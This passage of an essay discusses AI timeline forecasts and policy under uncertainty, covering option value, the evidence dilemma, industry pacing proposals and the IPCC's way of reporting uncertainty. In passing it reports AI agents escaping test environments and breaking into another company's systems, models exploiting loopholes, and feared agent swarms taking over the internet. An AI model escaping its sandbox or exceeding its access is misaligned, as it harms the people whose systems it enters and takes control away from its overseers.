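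A government can also take a small step now and decide on the rest later. Suppose a measure that costs 2 would halve the damage if transformation came in the first year. In this example, the measure is the best choice when the chance of transformation that year is between 4% and 12.5%. The government should wait if the chance is lower and prepare in full if it is higher.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) describes much of AI safety policy so far as small steps of this kind. Anthropic and other advocates pushed for measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. They did so partly because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take. By June 2026 Amodei thought these measures were no longer enough, which is consistent with the arithmetic for someone whose near-term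 probability has risen.

### The evidence dilemma

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that governments face an *evidence dilemma*. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The evidence tends to come late. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, a discussion from September 2026, the panellists said AI's abilities were advancing faster than the science needed to understand them. They were referring to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Researchers already knew that single models exploit loopholes, but the scale of the coordination was new.

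Not knowing which measures would help is a better reason to delay than not knowing when transformation will come. In the sums above, if preparation today works only half the time because nobody yet knows what to prepare for, its average cost rises from 10 to 25. If another year would also show which measures work, waiting has the lower average cost unless the chance of transformation in the first year is above about 24%.

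Many researchers want governments to rely more on evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that AI policy should draw on scientific understanding and speed up the production of evidence. Governments could, for example, encourage companies to test models before release, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Rishi Bommasani and his co-author Arvind Narayanan both expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, so they have more reason than most to think there is time to learn.

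In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that a high standard of proof favours delay and leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to put off regulation. The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the government in the example could not wait for better information, it should prepare whenever the chance of transformation was above 10%. If it required a 90% chance before preparing, it would do nothing at 50%, and lose 50 on average to save 10.

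The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. No predicted date for transformative AI has evidence like that behind it, so someone who asks for more evidence may simply want to know the answer. Unlike the tobacco companies, AI companies are also among those asking for regulation.

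The two papers have more in common than their titles suggest. Most of the 15 aims for regulators that Casper and his co-authors list would help governments find out what is happening, for example by registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. The burden of these measures is small compared with the possible harm, and they make later decisions better whichever timeline is correct. The dispute is mainly over more burdensome rules, such as limits on training, where a mistake in either direction would do serious harm.

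Karnofsky made the case for acting before experts agree by imagining that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not yet exist. He argued that it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the field to form before trying to cut emissions. He accepted some risk of fooling himself in order to act in time. That is sensible when acting takes little money or effort. But people who act on every alarming argument that experts have not yet examined will also put a good deal of money and effort into dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

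### The calls to slow development

Arrow and Fisher's argument can support opposite policies, depending on which step people think they can't undo. People who fear that legislators will pass bad laws and never repeal them will want to delay regulation, while people who fear that self-improving AI could escape human control will want to delay building it until there is more evidence.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic now makes the second argument, though he rejected it three years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. On this reasoning, a delay is useful only if people learn something during it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so he compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current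 models misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the danger.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that no safety incident caused the delay and that the waiting period might get longer.

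Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse, and that it is moving more than a hundred additional technical staff to safety and security work.

Amodei (2026) also wants Congress to slow the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a five-part law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside each company, speed limits on self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees, so they could supply some of the evidence that outside forecasters now lack. Amodei still considers a complete pause unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

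OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

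OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although they help competitors see where the company stands. With shared figures, forecasters could predict perplexity and check their predictions every year. But nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to the ability to do a particular job, so a limit based on perplexity could take effect too early or too late.

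Critics doubt that the companies should be choosing the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to regulate it. Scientific American reported similar suspicions about an earlier Anthropic proposal, made in June, days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that the head of OpenAI worries about a pace he helps to set.

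Postponing a model or pausing a release costs a company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay is. But these delays have small effects. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-week delay makes the horizons of one company's models about 23% shorter on any given date than they would otherwise have been. If a company trains a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 11 or 12%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by half to three-quarters. The true effect is even smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

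Forecasters nevertheless have to take the announcements into account. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists both as relevant to two predictions, superhuman programming in 2027 and general AI in 2028. Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI much when they gave their November dates. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 60% chance by a certain date without a slowdown and 20% with one. If a slowdown is 25% likely, the overall chance is 50%. If news from the companies raises the likelihood of a slowdown to 50%, the overall chance falls to 40%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about how hard the milestone is.

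Readers therefore need all three numbers, because they can't tell from a single figure whether the forecaster doubts the technology or expects governments to intervene. Amodei makes a related point about danger when he objects to people who treat AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds. The date of AGI isn't fixed either, and a forecast that frightens people into slowing down may turn out wrong because they believed it. Forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody can check the "no slowdown" forecast if a slowdown happens.

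### How climate scientists report uncertainty

For decades, climate scientists have had to explain uncertain forecasts to governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave its authors rules for doing so in a guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010).

The note distinguishes *likelihood* from *confidence*, which people often confuse. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence describes how far to trust a finding, and depends on the quality and amount of the evidence and on how well experts agree. Authors express confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and the note warns readers not to treat these as probabilities. We can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone might also give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, but that figure deserves less confidence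 because experts interpret the evidence in contradictory ways.

A 50% forecast that rests on thin evidence might move to 20% or 80% after a year of new evidence, whereas another toss of a fair coin would tell you almost nothing about the odds for the next one. Waiting is therefore more useful when the evidence is thin. An expert who gives both a probability and a level of confidence tells the government how worried to be and how much it might soon learn.

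The note also tells authors how much to claim. Its categories carry over to AI fairly well:

| What the experts know | What they should report | A comparable question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| They don't understand the process, or can't measure it | The evidence and the extent of agreement, with no confidence level or probability | How people will live after superintelligence |
| The direction of a change, or its rough size | That direction or size, with a confidence level if possible | AI's effect on productivity over ten years |
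| A range | The range, with a probability if possible | How much faster Anthropic's progress has become |
| The chance of an event | A probability, provided that confidence is high | Whether a model will reach a given benchmark score next year |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or several points on it | METR's longest time horizon a year from now |

Applied strictly, these rules would stop experts from giving any probability for AGI, since nobody can claim high confidence in one. That would suit a scientific review, but it would leave the government in the earlier example without the number it needs. A forecaster can instead give the probability and say they have low confidence in it. The IPCC can get well-tested numbers from other sources, such as physical climate models, but people who plan for AI often have nothing better than a rough judgement.

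The IPCC also gives its likelihood words fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66%. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) that readers misunderstood such words even with the definitions in front of them, tending to read "very likely" as much less than 90%. Readers did better when the number appeared beside the word, and adding it takes a writer almost no effort.

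### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out their doubts because they think the public will stop listening if they admit them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, people read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a written statement that the figure might be higher or lower.

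People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and had little effect on their trust in its source. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. But the figures described the present, and readers may be less forgiving of a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong.

Two other sets of experiments come closer to forecasting. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies in which people received advice before predicting an uncertain event. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) tested how an apparent failure affects an expert's credibility. Participants read an expert's forecast that a geological event was unlikely, then learned that it had happened. The expert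 lost less credibility if the forecast had been a number, such as 20%, than if it had been only a word.

None of these experiments involved AI, where many readers already suspect the forecasters' motives. Still, the experiments suggest that ordinary readers are unlikely to judge an expert harshly for saying "about 20%, but I have low confidence in that", though journalists and rival experts may be harsher.

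### Overconfidence, silence and vague warnings

Overconfident forecasts do most harm when people act on them. When Geoffrey Hinton made his 2016 forecast about radiology, he also advised people to stop training radiologists. Training one takes about a decade, so if medical schools had followed his advice, patients would have faced a shortage that took years to correct. His forecast about the technology was easier to defend than his advice, which also depended on his being right about how hospitals would use it.

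Failed alarms also make later ones less persuasive. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) dismisses Anthropic's June call for an option to slow AI partly because "these are the folks" who worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. The writer concedes that they may be right this time. Stating a probability in 2019 would have helped, because GPT-2's apparent harmlessness would hardly count against a forecast that gave serious harm a 5% chance, whereas readers remember an unquantified warning as a failed prediction.

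Silence distorts public opinion in a different way. Suppose five experts privately put the chance of AGI by some date at 60%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%, an average of 28%. If only the first expert publishes a forecast, the public hears 60%. The other four may have thought it responsible to keep quiet, but they left readers with a forecast more than twice the group's average. If experts with short timelines stay silent for fear of ridicule, the public hears a forecast below the average instead.

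Vague words let experts speak without committing themselves, but people can read very different odds into them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. An official who read the estimate had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

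AI companies use similar language. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. "Could" is consistent with a chance of 5% or 90%. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. His warning is better than most because it gives a period, but it also lacks a probability, and nobody could safely test whether a swarm had the ability.

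A warning can still be useful when its author can't put a number on it. If an engineer hears an odd noise from a bridge, the public should know before the engineer has worked out the chance of collapse. But Pachocki and Amodei have had years to think about their subject, and they see evidence that outsiders don't, so they could say whether they mean one chance in ten or two in three.

### Tests for stating, widening or withholding a forecast

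In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast is a good test case for these ideas because it is bold, recent and important if true.

By Good's reasoning, an expert should state a number if it could change what somebody does. At the costs in the earlier example, a government that believed even the group's lowest figure would prepare immediately. Erdil's 20% chance of such AI before 2029 implies about a 9% chance in the first year, so a government that believed him would have almost equally good reasons to wait or prepare. The group and Erdil were therefore both right to publish their figures.

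Kent's experience suggests asking whether two readers would understand the forecast the same way. They would agree on what "35%" and "before 2028" mean, but could disagree about "virtually all tasks". If AI outperforms experts at mathematics, programming and law but still designs poor experiments in January 2028, some readers will say the forecast came true. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by setting a percentage of tasks and having a panel vote. Lifland and colleagues should keep their number but add a similar rule.

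The forecast also depends on what companies and governments do. The group states its assumption that there will be no substantial slowdown, which most forecasters don't do. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their plans on 30 November, so readers now need the group's probability of a slowdown and its forecast if one happens.

Following the IPCC's distinction, the members should state their confidence separately, and here it should be low because most of the new evidence comes from one company over one year. The spread from 35 to 65% shows only how far the members differ from one another, and all of them could be wrong for the same reason. A minister would learn more from "about 50%, low confidence" than from "35 to 65%".

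Ord's argument about disagreement supports widening the forecast. A reader who trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally should put the chance that AI will surpass every expert before 2029 at about 35%, since Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Kokotajlo should also move his estimate partway toward Erdil's if his only reason for disagreeing is a feeling that Erdil is too cautious.

Grace found in her surveys that AI researchers' predicted dates shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded. Experts should check their own forecasts for this problem by naming the year for a 50% chance and, separately, giving the chance for a fixed year. If the two answers conflict badly, they should widen the forecast until it covers both. If the wider forecast rules out almost nothing, it is more honest to report having no useful estimate. Lifland and colleagues derive their dates and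 probabilities from the same distributions, so their answers should agree, although that doesn't show that the distributions are right.

Secrecy seldom justifies withholding a conclusion, even when it justifies withholding the details. METR, for example, published its estimate for Anthropic without the redacted evidence. Lifland and colleagues reveal no company secrets, so secrecy gave them no reason to keep their forecast private.

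Experts would have better grounds for silence if asked for the probability that people will be happier in 2040 because of AI. To answer, they would have to know what AI will be able to do, who will control it and how societies will respond, and nobody understands those processes well enough to measure them. The IPCC's rule for such cases is to describe the evidence and the disagreements without giving a number.
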